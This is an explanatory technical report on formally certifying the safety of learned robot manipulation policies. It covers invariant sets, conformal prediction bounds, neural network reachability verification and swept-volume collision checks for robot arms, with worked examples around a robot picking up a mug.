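# Formal Safety Certification for Learned Robot Manipulation Policies

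## Learned manipulation policies and what a safety guarantee says

A robot manipulation policy is a controller that decides how a robot arm and its gripper move when handling objects. In a learned policy, the controller is a neural network that maps camera images, measurements from the robot and sometimes a written instruction to arm and gripper commands. Its behaviour comes from training data rather than rules an engineer wrote. Formal safety certification would mean that an outside body accepts evidence, including mathematical proof, that a robot under such a policy stays within stated limits for a stated use.

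Inspecting the network does not supply that evidence. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that most recent models that take both images and instructions have between three and seven billion parameters, and that some with almost perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Mistakes can also do more harm than a chatbot's, because an unsafe action changes the physical world and may be impossible to undo. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists this first among the difficulties. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 manipulation models against 149 criteria for industrial use, with help from a language model whose results they compared with expert judgements. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria.

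### The arm and the policy

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motor-driven joints. The device at the end of the chain, usually a gripper, is called the end effector. Its position takes three numbers and its orientation another three, so an arm with seven joints has one more than this requires and can swing its elbow while holding the gripper still. Many policies command only the gripper, and a low-level controller, usually conventional software, works out the joint movements, as *VoxelSBFL* (2026) describes for robots of this type. A proof about the gripper's path therefore does not cover the elbow unless it also covers the low-level controller. Other policies output joint velocities or force signals directly, as Kube and colleagues note.

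Developers train policies with demonstrations, reinforcement learning, or both. To provide demonstrations, a person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the network until its commands resemble the person's. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, distinguishes what such a policy has been shown to do from how reliably it does it, and lists compounding errors as one cause of the gap. A small error moves the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the policy's next command is slightly worse, so the arm drifts further.

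In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task and receives a reward based on the result. RECAP, a method in Kadam and Parsa's survey, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections, and estimates how much better than expected each action turned out. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, but it puts no limit on what the robot can do when it fails. Neither rewards nor demonstrations set such a limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the known consequences: policies that collect reward in ways nobody intended, and policies that fit their demonstrations too closely.

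A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a large manipulation policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

$I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's measurements of itself, such as joint angles. Each call to the policy outputs an action chunk $A_t$, a short sequence of $H$ actions that the robot executes before the next call. The vertical bar means that the policy defines a probability distribution over chunks given these inputs, so in many models two calls with identical inputs can return different movements.

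In SmolVLA, a small open model, a chunk holds 50 actions of seven numbers each: three for the change in gripper position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper command (*Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff*, 2026). Other models use chunks as short as four actions. Chunks reduce compounding errors, but during a chunk the robot acts on old images. π0, another VLA policy, is called every 500 milliseconds, and each call takes at most 100 milliseconds to compute (*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, 2026). A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres between calls. Some systems compute the next chunk while the current one runs, which avoids a pause at each boundary but means that the actions due during the computation can no longer change.

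### A mug on a crowded table

A seven-joint arm stands at the edge of a kitchen table. One camera points down at the table and another is mounted on the arm's wrist. The instruction is "pick up the mug". The mug is nearly full of hot coffee, a drinking glass stands five centimetres to its left, and plates and a cereal box crowd the space behind. A person sits opposite, with one hand on the table about 20 centimetres from the mug.

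Much of the research on robot safety deals with collisions, and the worst outcome in this scene is a blow to the hand. The arm can also do harm in other ways, each of which depends on quantities that the sensors measure only partly.

| Hazard | What decides whether it happens | What the sensors may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The arm strikes the person's hand | Position and speed of every link and of the hand | The hand, when the arm blocks the camera's view |
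| The gripper crushes a finger against the mug | The same, and the contact force | Force, if the gripper has no force sensor |
| The glass topples | Where the arm touches it, how hard, and how full it is | The outline of clear glass |
| The coffee spills | Tilt and acceleration of the mug, and the level of the coffee | The level, when the view is from the side |
| The mug drops | Grip force, friction and weight | A wet handle |
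| The mug cracks in the gripper | Grip force and the strength of the wall | A hairline crack |

The last rows involve a trade-off because a firmer grip makes a drop less likely but a crack more likely. A test that checks only for collisions would pass a robot that pours coffee over the hand without touching it.

### State, observation and invariance

The state is everything about the robot and the scene that determines what happens next, including the joint angles and speeds, the position of the glass, the level of the coffee and the movement of the hand. The observation is the part of the state that the sensors measure. Most VLA policies use only the current observation, so when the forearm passes over the glass, the glass disappears from the policy's input. The glass is still part of the state, and the arm can still knock it over.

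The safe set is the set of states that count as safe. Engineers usually describe it with inequalities, such as requiring that the distance between arm and hand stay above zero, the mug tilt less than some angle, and the grip force stay between two limits. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term this way for learned controllers. Choosing the inequalities is a human judgement, and a proof does not cover hazards that the inequalities leave out.

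A robot whose state is in the safe set now may still be unable to stay there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed, but braking cannot prevent a crash. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, one from which every path the machine can follow ends in a forbidden state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) stresses that whether a robot can still avoid an obstacle depends not only on distance but also on the robot's speed, its actuators, the range of its sensors and the movement of the obstacle.

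The same calculation works on the table. Let $d$ be the distance from gripper to hand, $v$ the speed at which the gripper approaches and $a$ the strongest braking that the arm can produce. If the hand stays still, the gripper stops in time when

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 0.5 metres per second, with braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, the right-hand side, $v^2/(2a)$, is five centimetres. A gripper moving at that speed four centimetres from the hand has not touched anything yet, but it will hit the hand even if it brakes. If $d$ is above the limit, braking preserves the inequality, because $d$ and $v^2/(2a)$ both shrink at rate $v$, so their difference stays constant until the arm stops.

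If the controller brakes in time, the states that satisfy this inequality form an invariant set, meaning a set that the system never leaves under that controller once it is inside. Proving safety involves finding an invariant set that lies within the safe set and contains the starting state. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that currently break no rule the constraint set, and reserve "safe set" for the invariant part. They also point out that invariance is a property of the system together with its controller. The safety of a policy therefore depends on the arm, the low-level controller and the scene it is used with.

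Suppose that, in the mug scene, nothing between the policy and the arm can interrupt a chunk. If the chunk drives the gripper towards the hand, the arm may travel 25 centimetres before the next call to the policy, and it needs another five to stop. The hand is only 20 centimetres from the mug. A proof for this scene would need slower movement or a component that reacts faster than the policy, such as a safety filter that passes safe commands and changes or replaces unsafe ones.

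Braking can also cause harm. At 2.5 metres per second squared, the surface of the coffee tilts by about 14 degrees. In a mug eight centimetres wide, this raises the coffee by a centimetre at the edge, even without sloshing, so the arm can avoid the hand but spill the coffee. There may be states from which no command satisfies every inequality. *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm* (2022) warns that an industrial robot's motor limits can leave it with no safe command even when avoiding collisions is the only requirement. A designer has to ensure in advance that the robot does not enter such states.

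### Three kinds of claim

The word "guarantee" covers claims that rest on very different evidence.

A conditional guarantee is a proof that safety holds if listed assumptions about the model, sensing and timing hold. For the mug, the guarantee might be that the arm never strikes the hand if the arm can always brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, the cameras place the hand within two centimetres of its true position, the hand moves no faster than a stated speed, and no command arrives more than 100 milliseconds late. Such a proof covers every state in the model, including states that nobody has tested. Its weakness is that it depends on the assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. For example, a sleeve over the hand may be enough to break the two-centimetre assumption.

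A probabilistic guarantee from calibration data needs no model of the camera or the network. The developer chooses an error rate, then collects examples and calculates a threshold for the robot to use. The guarantee depends on the new situation being of the same kind as the examples, rather than on physical assumptions.

A developer can estimate a failure rate statistically by running the robot, recording how often it breaks a glass, and calculating a range for the true rate. If 59 independent runs pass without a broken glass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Claiming a rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Commercial aviation standards require some failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, which no laboratory could show by counting. The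 estimate also applies only to the policy tested and the conditions of the trials, so the trials have to be repeated if the network is retrained.

Falsification searches for a case in which the robot breaks its specification. It is good at finding faults, but Manganaris and colleagues point out that a search that finds none does not prove the robot will always meet its specification.

### The basic rule of conformal prediction

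Conformal prediction is the usual method behind the probabilistic guarantees. It sets a threshold from calibration data so that a stated error rate holds for new data of the same kind. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains the method for robots and other autonomous systems.

Suppose that a developer sets up 50 tables, asks the perception software where the glass stands, and measures with a ruler how far off the answer is. Each error, in centimetres, is a calibration score. For $K$ scores and an error rate $\delta$, the rule is to sort the scores and take the one in position

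$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 scores and an error rate of 5%, $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. If that score is 1.8 centimetres, then on the next table the software will place the glass within 1.8 centimetres of its true position with a probability of at least 95%.

This holds because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the errors are ranked, so the chance that it falls in the first 49 is 49/51, or about 96%. The argument doesn't depend on how the software works, and a poor detector yields a large threshold. At an error rate of 5%, the developer needs at least 19 scores for a finite threshold. With 18 scores, even the largest covers the new error with a probability of only 18/19, or 94.7%, which is short of the required 95%, so the rule returns infinity.

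The argument requires the calibration data and the new case to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally explains this as a sequence that is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this requirement. Fifty tidy tables followed by one crowded table do not, because the crowded table always comes last and probably produces the largest error. Fifty consecutive frames from a single video are also unsuitable, because neighbouring frames share the same errors. Exchangeability can also fail if the robot changes its behaviour because of the threshold, since it may then visit scenes that the calibration data never included.

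Even with exchangeable data, the 95% is an average. Lindemann and colleagues stress that it holds over repeated draws of both the calibration data and the test case, not for an individual run of the robot. They also give the distribution of true coverage across calibration sets when the scores vary continuously. With 50 scores and a 5% error rate, this distribution implies that about 28% of calibration sets give a threshold with true coverage below 95%, and about 3% give one below 90%. Coverage varies less between calibration sets when each set contains more data.

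The 95% is also an average over scenes, so the software can meet it while being accurate on every table with an opaque cup and wrong on most tables with a clear glass. Coverage for the scene at hand matters more to the person at the table than the overall rate, but no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

Developers can combine the claims by using the 1.8 centimetres as a perception error bound, a stated maximum difference between where an object is and where the sensors place it, in a conditional proof that the arm never touches the glass. The proof's conclusion is then guaranteed only at the same 95% level as the bound. A failure rate of one in twenty may be tolerable for a warning light, but not for an arm that could hit someone's hand.

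### Verification and certification

Verification establishes whether a system meets its stated requirements. Formal verification does this by proof. Model checking, for example, explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample. Hobbs and colleagues summarize verification as "Did we build the system right?" and contrast it with validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build.

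Certification is an outside body's decision to accept evidence that a system meets a set of criteria for a stated use. For a robot arm, those criteria come largely from machinery standards and law. Suppose a team proves that the gripper never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second within 20 centimetres of a detected hand. That verifies the property, but a certifier would still want to know how often the software fails to detect a hand, whether that speed is slow enough when the gripper is holding hot coffee, and whether the proof covers the elbow. Approval for handling mugs in a staff kitchen would not extend to handling knives or to working in a nursery.

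Developers retrain learned policies often, and each new version is, for the purpose of a proof about the network, a different system.

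## Verifying the policy network itself

The most direct way to prove that a learned policy is safe is to analyse its network together with the equations of the robot it controls. A developer chooses a set of starting states, bounds the commands that the network can output for them, and calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later. That set becomes the starting point for the next step. If $f$ gives the next state and $\pi$ is the network, each new set $\hat X_{t+1}$ must satisfy

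$$\hat X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in \hat X_t \,\}.$$

Together, these sets contain the reachable set, which is all the states the robot could occupy within the time analysed. If none of them overlaps the unsafe region, the robot cannot enter that region during this time, provided $f$ describes the robot correctly. If one does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist only of states the robot can never reach.

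Much of the research on network verification proves statements about a network's outputs alone, without modeling the robot. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on eight teams whose tools competed on such problems. Such a tool could prove that a network never commands more than a certain speed for a given set of inputs. But whether the gripper hits the hand depends on the whole sequence of commands and on how the arm responds to them.

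### Bounding the network's output

A simple network alternates weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value each number in the network can take. They are quick to compute but treat numbers that vary together as independent.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each number depends on the input. For a neuron whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, it encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

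$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{h(z-l)}{h-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Any slope $\alpha$ in this range gives a valid lower line, so a tool can adjust the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. CROWN is a widely used method of this type.

Exact methods consider both cases of every ReLU. A mixed-integer program adds a variable $\delta$ for each neuron, equal to 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and describes the output $y$ by

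$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le h\delta, \quad y \le z - l(1-\delta), \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

These constraints leave $y = \max(0,z)$ as the only solution. A satisfiability solver searches the same cases for an input that breaks the requirement. If it rules out every case, the requirement holds. With $k$ neurons that could be on or off, there are up to $2^k$ cases. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) notes that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

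A verifier is sound if everything it declares safe is safe. It is complete if it eventually settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound makes linear relaxation complete for a network on its own. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the set of inputs, or splits the problem by whether a neuron is on or off, and bounds each case separately. When the network controls a robot, the tool usually has to approximate the equations of motion as well, so verification can be inconclusive even if the tool analyzes the network exactly.

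### A worked example

Let $x$ be the gripper's offset from its target, and let the robot move according to $x' = x + 0.1u$. A network with two hidden neurons computes

$$u = -2\max(0,x) + 2\max(0,-x) = -2x,$$

so each step multiplies the offset by 0.8. If the offset starts between −1 and 1, then after ten steps it lies within $0.8^{10} = 0.107$ of zero.

Interval bounds place each hidden neuron between 0 and 1 and therefore $u$ between −2 and 2, which is its exact range. The next calculation, which adds $0.1u$ to $x$, introduces the error by combining $x = 1$ with $u = 2$, although the network outputs 2 only when $x = -1$. The bound on the offset grows to 1.2 after one step and to $1.2^{10} = 6.19$ after ten, which is 58 times the true value. The controller steadily approaches its target, but by this calculation it could be moving away. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) points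 out that some published methods introduce this kind of error by assuming that the controller could output its extreme values at every state.

Linear relaxation avoids the error because it keeps $x$ in the formula for $u$. With $l = -1$ and $h = 1$, the two lines give $u \le 1 - x - 2\alpha x$, and therefore

$$x' \le (0.9 - 0.2\alpha)\,x + 0.1.$$

The right-hand side is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals $1 - 0.2\alpha$. With a slope of 0, the bound neither grows nor shrinks. A slope of one half shrinks it by a factor of 0.9 per step, to 0.349 after ten steps. A slope of 1 shrinks it at the true rate, a factor of 0.8 per step, and gives the exact answer of 0.107 after ten steps. The lower bound follows by symmetry. Adjusting the slope is enough to remove all the looseness in this example, but in larger networks some usually remains, and the tool has to split the problem into parts.

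With more than one state variable, the shape of the sets matters too. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide to enclose it. After eight such turns, the true square is back where it started, but a tool that draws a new upright box at every step ends up with a box 16 times too wide. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces such losses with CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound tool that can express the bounds at later steps in terms of the starting state. CLIPPER still reports its results as upright boxes, which is probably why it took 79 seconds on a model of a turning car. CORA, a tool with more flexible shapes, verified the same model in 13 seconds.

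A controller that updates more often can be harder to verify, even if it controls the robot better, because errors build up at every step. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) describe earlier results in which raising the control frequency reduced the range of states that researchers could prove safe. They therefore replace the network with a set of local linear models, each with an error margin, so that the analysis no longer advances one network call at a time.

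### The largest systems verified so far

An annual competition compares tools for verifying systems in which a neural network controls a machine. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. None of the controllers has more than about 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The table shows some of the larger networks and harder problems, with times from tools that modelled the controller's update interval.

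| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the network | Motion analysed | Time to a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 s | 33 s (CORA), 3,466 s (CROWN-Reach) |
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | 0.5 s (JuliaReach) |
| Double pendulum | 4 | At most about 1,000 neurons in total | 1 s | 67 s (CROWN-Reach), 825 s (JuliaReach) |
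| Simplified car | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | 7 s (JuliaReach) |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No proof |

The quadrotor is the largest system with a proof. CROWN-Reach had to divide the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers narrowed the starting ranges a hundredfold. Akinwande and colleagues tested a discrete-time version of the same quadrotor, which neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools they compared it with could certify.

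None of these systems is a manipulator. The double pendulum comes closest, with two links and a motor at each joint, but it has no gripper or camera and touches nothing. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, before counting any for the mug, the glass or the person's hand.

In small systems like these, the network is often the easier part to verify. On the simplified car, Akinwande and colleagues found that only seven of the 500 neurons could be either on or off in the first pass of the analysis. Most of the looseness came from approximating the car's motion, and CLIPPER did not need to split a neuron in any benchmark. The two mixed-integer tools in their comparison took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the same car. Those tools could handle only four of the 12 problems, mostly because they require ReLU networks.

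### Training a network for verification

How hard a controller is to verify also depends on how it was trained. The competition includes a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, and provides two controllers of the same size for it. The developers trained one in the standard way and the other on whole sets of states, so that small changes in its input have less effect on its output. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

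Chaudhury and colleagues include verification in the training itself. In every training iteration, CROWN calculates a box around the states that the robot could occupy at each step. The training then penalises boxes that overlap obstacles or lie far from the goal, and also penalises the total volume of the boxes,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vol}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \prod_i \left(\bar x_{t,i} - \underline{x}_{t,i}\right),$$

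where $\bar x_{t,i}$ and $\underline{x}_{t,i}$ are the upper and lower bounds on state variable $i$ at step $t$. They trained two controllers for a simple vehicle, one with a heavy weight on this term and one with a light weight. The vehicles behaved almost identically, but the bounds for the first were much tighter.

In another experiment, the box for step 23 lay entirely inside the box for step 22, so the earlier box is an invariant set and the proof extends beyond the steps analysed. The largest system they trained was a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, whose policy network had hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons. It avoided two obstacles over 20 steps.

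Penalties encourage safety but do not guarantee it, so the trained controller can still fail the check. The method also requires equations of motion during training, and a developer who trains a manipulation policy from demonstrations usually has none for the objects on the table.

### Errors in the estimated state

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives the true state. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) allow for sensor error by writing the state estimate as $\hat x = x + e$, where $e$ can take any value within a stated bound. When the controller is a network, they propose using a verifier to bound the commands the network could output under every permitted error, then checking whether the worst sequence of commands within those bounds could lead to failure. This check uses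 value functions, which give each state a safety margin. They apply the approach to an aircraft taxiing along a runway and to a rover.

In the worked example, the command becomes $u = -2(x + e)$. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction, a half-width of $r$ becomes

$$r' = 0.8r + 0.2\varepsilon,$$

which settles at $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. With a perception error bound of 1.8 centimetres, as in the earlier calibration example, the proof can bring the gripper to within 1.8 centimetres of its target but no closer. Lin and colleagues note that a developer can always choose a bound large enough to cover every error, but a larger bound makes the analysis more conservative.

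This approach needs a controller that works from an estimate of the state, and a VLA policy does not produce one.

### Cameras and image generators

When a controller receives positions and speeds, a developer can describe its possible inputs as a range for each number. Describing all the images a kitchen could produce is much harder, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues say no established mathematical method exists for doing so. A developer can define a precise set by letting each pixel of one photograph vary slightly, but that set mostly covers small changes in brightness. Moving a glass by one centimetre changes the pixels along its edges by far more than that set allows.

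One approach is to replace the camera with a generative model. In the taxiing system that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analyse, a generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, along with two numbers that represent other variation, and produces an image of the runway. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network whose inputs are a few numbers, and ordinary verification tools can analyse it. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) also joins this network to the equations of motion and combines several time steps into one larger network. This preserves the link between state and command that the interval calculation lost in the worked example.

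Akinwande and colleagues describe how this worked for an emergency brake that makes 20 decisions per second. The earlier researchers divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and could combine at most three steps before the network became too large. For 38.7% of the cells, they found neither a proof of safety nor a simulated crash. One method Akinwande and colleagues use for these remaining cells doesn't involve the network. It counts a cell as safe if drag alone would stop the car in time.

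A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others. The taxiing generator uses two numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, to represent every difference between images taken from the same position. To make verification feasible, its developers also reduced the camera image from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones. If an image 16 pixels wide showed one metre of table, each pixel would cover about six centimetres, more than the gap between the mug and the glass.

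A generator for the table would also need inputs for every plate, the cereal box, the person's hand and the level of the coffee. The developer could compare the generator's images with photographs, but this would give statistical evidence about the scenes photographed and would not make the result a proof about the real camera.

### Size, randomness and contact

Even with a suitable generator, the policy itself would be too large for the methods that have produced proofs so far. The quadrotor's network has roughly 9,000 parameters, while the smallest typical VLA policy has three billion, over 300,000 times as many. Linear relaxation runs on graphics processors and can handle larger networks than mixed-integer programs can, but its bounds may be too loose to prove anything useful. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which the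 most precise methods scale poorly. Its approach adds backward analysis, which finds the states that lead into a given region.

Many VLA policies draw random numbers, which a verifier can treat as additional inputs if they are bounded, like the extra numbers in the image generators. A policy that produces movements by refining random noise may need one random number for every number in its output, or 350 additional inputs per call for a SmolVLA chunk. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution are unbounded, so the developer has to either build a limit into the policy or restrict the proof to a chosen range, which leaves out a small fraction of calls.

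Contact causes a different problem because the force on a mug changes abruptly when a gripper touches it, whereas the quadrotor and the pendulum move according to smooth equations. If the calculated set includes states on both sides of that contact, the tool has to follow both cases. The mug may then stick or slip, and the glass beside it may slide or topple. Ten independent contacts that may or may not happen give 1,024 combinations, and each combination requires friction values that the developer may not know. A verifier can avoid these cases by proving only that the arm stays away from people and objects it is not meant to touch. It can do this without analyzing the network, by bounding the space that the arm could sweep before it stops, whatever the policy commands.

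## Computing the space the arm can sweep before it moves

A safety check can test each motion the policy proposes instead of analyzing the network. Before the arm moves, software calculates all the space the arm would pass through and allows the motion only if no obstacle lies in that space. The check uses the planned motion, the shape of the arm and the positions of the obstacles, so it doesn't depend on the size of the network, and developers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof.

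If the policy commands only the gripper, the low-level controller has to work out the joint angles before the check can start, because the check covers every link.

### Forward occupancy

Motion planners usually return a list of waypoints, and the standard check tests each one for collisions. *LARC* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of an arm reaching into a shelf, where the gripper clears the opening but the elbow nears the shelf's edge between two waypoints. Adding waypoints shortens the unchecked motion between them but does not eliminate it.

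A proof therefore has to cover whole intervals of time. Let $V_\ell(q)$ be the space that link $\ell$ fills when the joint angles are $q$. The forward occupancy of the link over an interval $I$ is all the space it fills at any moment in that interval:

$$FO_\ell(I) = \bigcup_{t \in I} V_\ell(q(t)).$$

The space a jointed arm sweeps has no exact formula, so software encloses it in a simpler shape. It splits the motion into short intervals, encloses each link over each interval, and measures the distance from every enclosure to every obstacle. If no enclosure touches an obstacle, the arm won't touch one at any point in the motion. An overlap is inconclusive, as in network verification, because the enclosure is larger than the space the arm sweeps.

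The choice of shape affects both speed and accuracy. A zonotope is a centre point $c$ plus any combination of fixed vectors $g_i$, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_i \beta_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

A zonotope built from three perpendicular vectors is a box, and one built from more vectors has more faces. Zonotopes are easy to add together, which helps when the position of one link depends on the link before it. A capsule is a cylinder with rounded ends, made up of all the points within a fixed radius of a line segment. A sphere is the simplest to test, because it is clear of an obstacle whenever the distance from its centre to the obstacle is greater than its radius.

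### A worked example

LARC, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, places a capsule around each link at the midpoint of the interval and then enlarges it by the furthest that any point on the link could move in half the interval. For an interval of length $2h$, this margin is

$$b_\ell = h \sum_j a_{\ell j}\, \bar\omega_j,$$

where $\bar\omega_j$ is the highest speed of joint $j$ during the interval and $a_{\ell j}$ is at least the distance from the axis of that joint to the furthest point on the capsule. The sum runs over the joints between the base and the link.

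If a link 0.4 metres long turns about one end at up to 1 radian per second, no point on it moves more than $0.05 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.02$ metres, or 20 millimetres, from its position at the midpoint of a 0.1-second interval. If the capsule is 15 millimetres from an obstacle at that midpoint, enlarging it by 20 millimetres makes it overlap the obstacle, so the test is inconclusive.

Halving the interval cuts the margin to 10 millimetres. The link can move up to 10 millimetres between the old midpoint and each new one, so the clearance at the new midpoints could be from 5 to 25 millimetres. If it is 15 millimetres at both, both halves pass and the whole interval is safe. If it is 5 millimetres at one, the software has to split that half again.

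Margins grow quickly along the arm. Suppose this link is the forearm, the shoulder also turns at 1 radian per second, and the far end of the forearm is 0.8 metres from the shoulder. The margin for the original interval becomes $0.05 \times (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.06$ metres, even if the joints turn in opposite directions and their movements partly cancel.

### From ARMTD to LARC

*Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) introduced ARMTD, a planner that chooses among motions in which every joint accelerates at a constant rate for half a second and then brakes to a stop over the next half second. Before the robot starts work, ARMTD computes zonotopes that contain the sine and cosine of each joint angle for every hundredth of a second of motion. During operation, it combines these zonotopes along the arm to enclose each link. The enclosures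 depend on the chosen accelerations, so an optimiser can search for accelerations that bring the arm closest to its next waypoint while keeping every enclosure clear of obstacles.

Holmes and colleagues tested ARMTD on 100 simulated tasks with 4 to 40 boxes. The arm reached 84 goals, stopped safely in the other 16 tasks and never collided. CHOMP, a planner that penalises collisions without ruling them out, reached 82 goals and collided in the other 18 tasks.

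The zonotopes were much larger than the space the arm needed. *Safe Planning for Articulated Robots Using Reachability-based Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (Michaux, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPARROWS, which encloses each joint in a sphere and covers the link between two joints with more spheres. SPARROWS and ARMTD were tested on a seven-joint arm among randomly placed 20-centimetre cubes, with 100 tasks for each number of cubes. With 40 cubes, SPARROWS reached 40 goals and ARMTD reached none. Limiting both planners to a quarter of the acceleration made ARMTD's sets smaller, and the two then tied at 79 goals with 10 cubes. With 40 cubes under the same limit, SPARROWS reached 34 goals and ARMTD reached two.

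CROWS uses a neural network to predict the spheres (Kwon, Michaux and colleagues, 2024, *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*). LARC checks finished motions rather than planning them. It tests each motion as a single interval, then splits only the intervals that fail, up to 512 pieces. The table gives the planners' results for 10, 20 and 40 cubes, in that order.

| Method | Enclosure | Result | Average computing time |
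|---|---|---|---|
| ARMTD (2020) | Zonotopes | 56, 17 and 0 goals out of 100 | 0.24, 0.38 and 0.51 s per planning step |
| SPARROWS (2024) | Spheres | 87, 62 and 40 goals out of 100 | 0.16, 0.18 and 0.24 s per planning step |
| CROWS (2024) | Predicted spheres plus a margin | 87, 58 and 37 goals out of 100 | 0.14, 0.16 and 0.21 s per planning step |
| LARC (2026) | Capsules | Certified 112 of 139 collision-free motions | 0.08 s per motion (median) |

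None of the three planners collided in these tests. They completed fewer tasks in cluttered scenes because they stopped when they could not find a motion that passed, although some of the random scenes may have had no solution. TrajOpt, another planner that only penalises collisions, collided in 94 of the 100 scenes with 40 cubes.

Feng and colleagues tested LARC on 160 simulated motions of a six-joint arm in an open space, through two window openings and into a shelf. They separately checked each motion at 250 points per second, using the arm's detailed shape, and found collisions in 21. LARC certified none of these 21, but it also rejected 27 of the 139 motions in which they found no collision, including 12 of the 32 through the narrower window. Using shorter time intervals would not let LARC certify all 27, because the capsules are wider than the links they enclose and LARC also requires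 10 millimetres of clearance.

Testing only where necessary made LARC about ten times as fast as checking all 512 pieces of every motion. In the open scene, one test per motion was enough. In the narrower window, LARC was only about three times as fast, so the computation takes longest in clutter, where the arm can least tolerate a delay.

### What a learned reachable set gives up

SPARROWS calculates spheres that provably contain the arm, while CROWS predicts them and then adds a margin to cover the network's mistakes. For each joint, the calibration score is the smallest increase in radius that makes the predicted sphere contain the true one:

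$$\delta_j = \max\big(\lVert c_j - \hat c_j \rVert + r_j - \hat r_j,\; 0\big).$$

Here $c_j$ and $r_j$ are the true centre and radius, and the hats mark the predictions. Kwon and colleagues collected 100,000 calibration samples and set the margin at the 99.9th percentile of the scores. The margins ranged from 0.5 millimetres near the base to 7.5 millimetres near the gripper.

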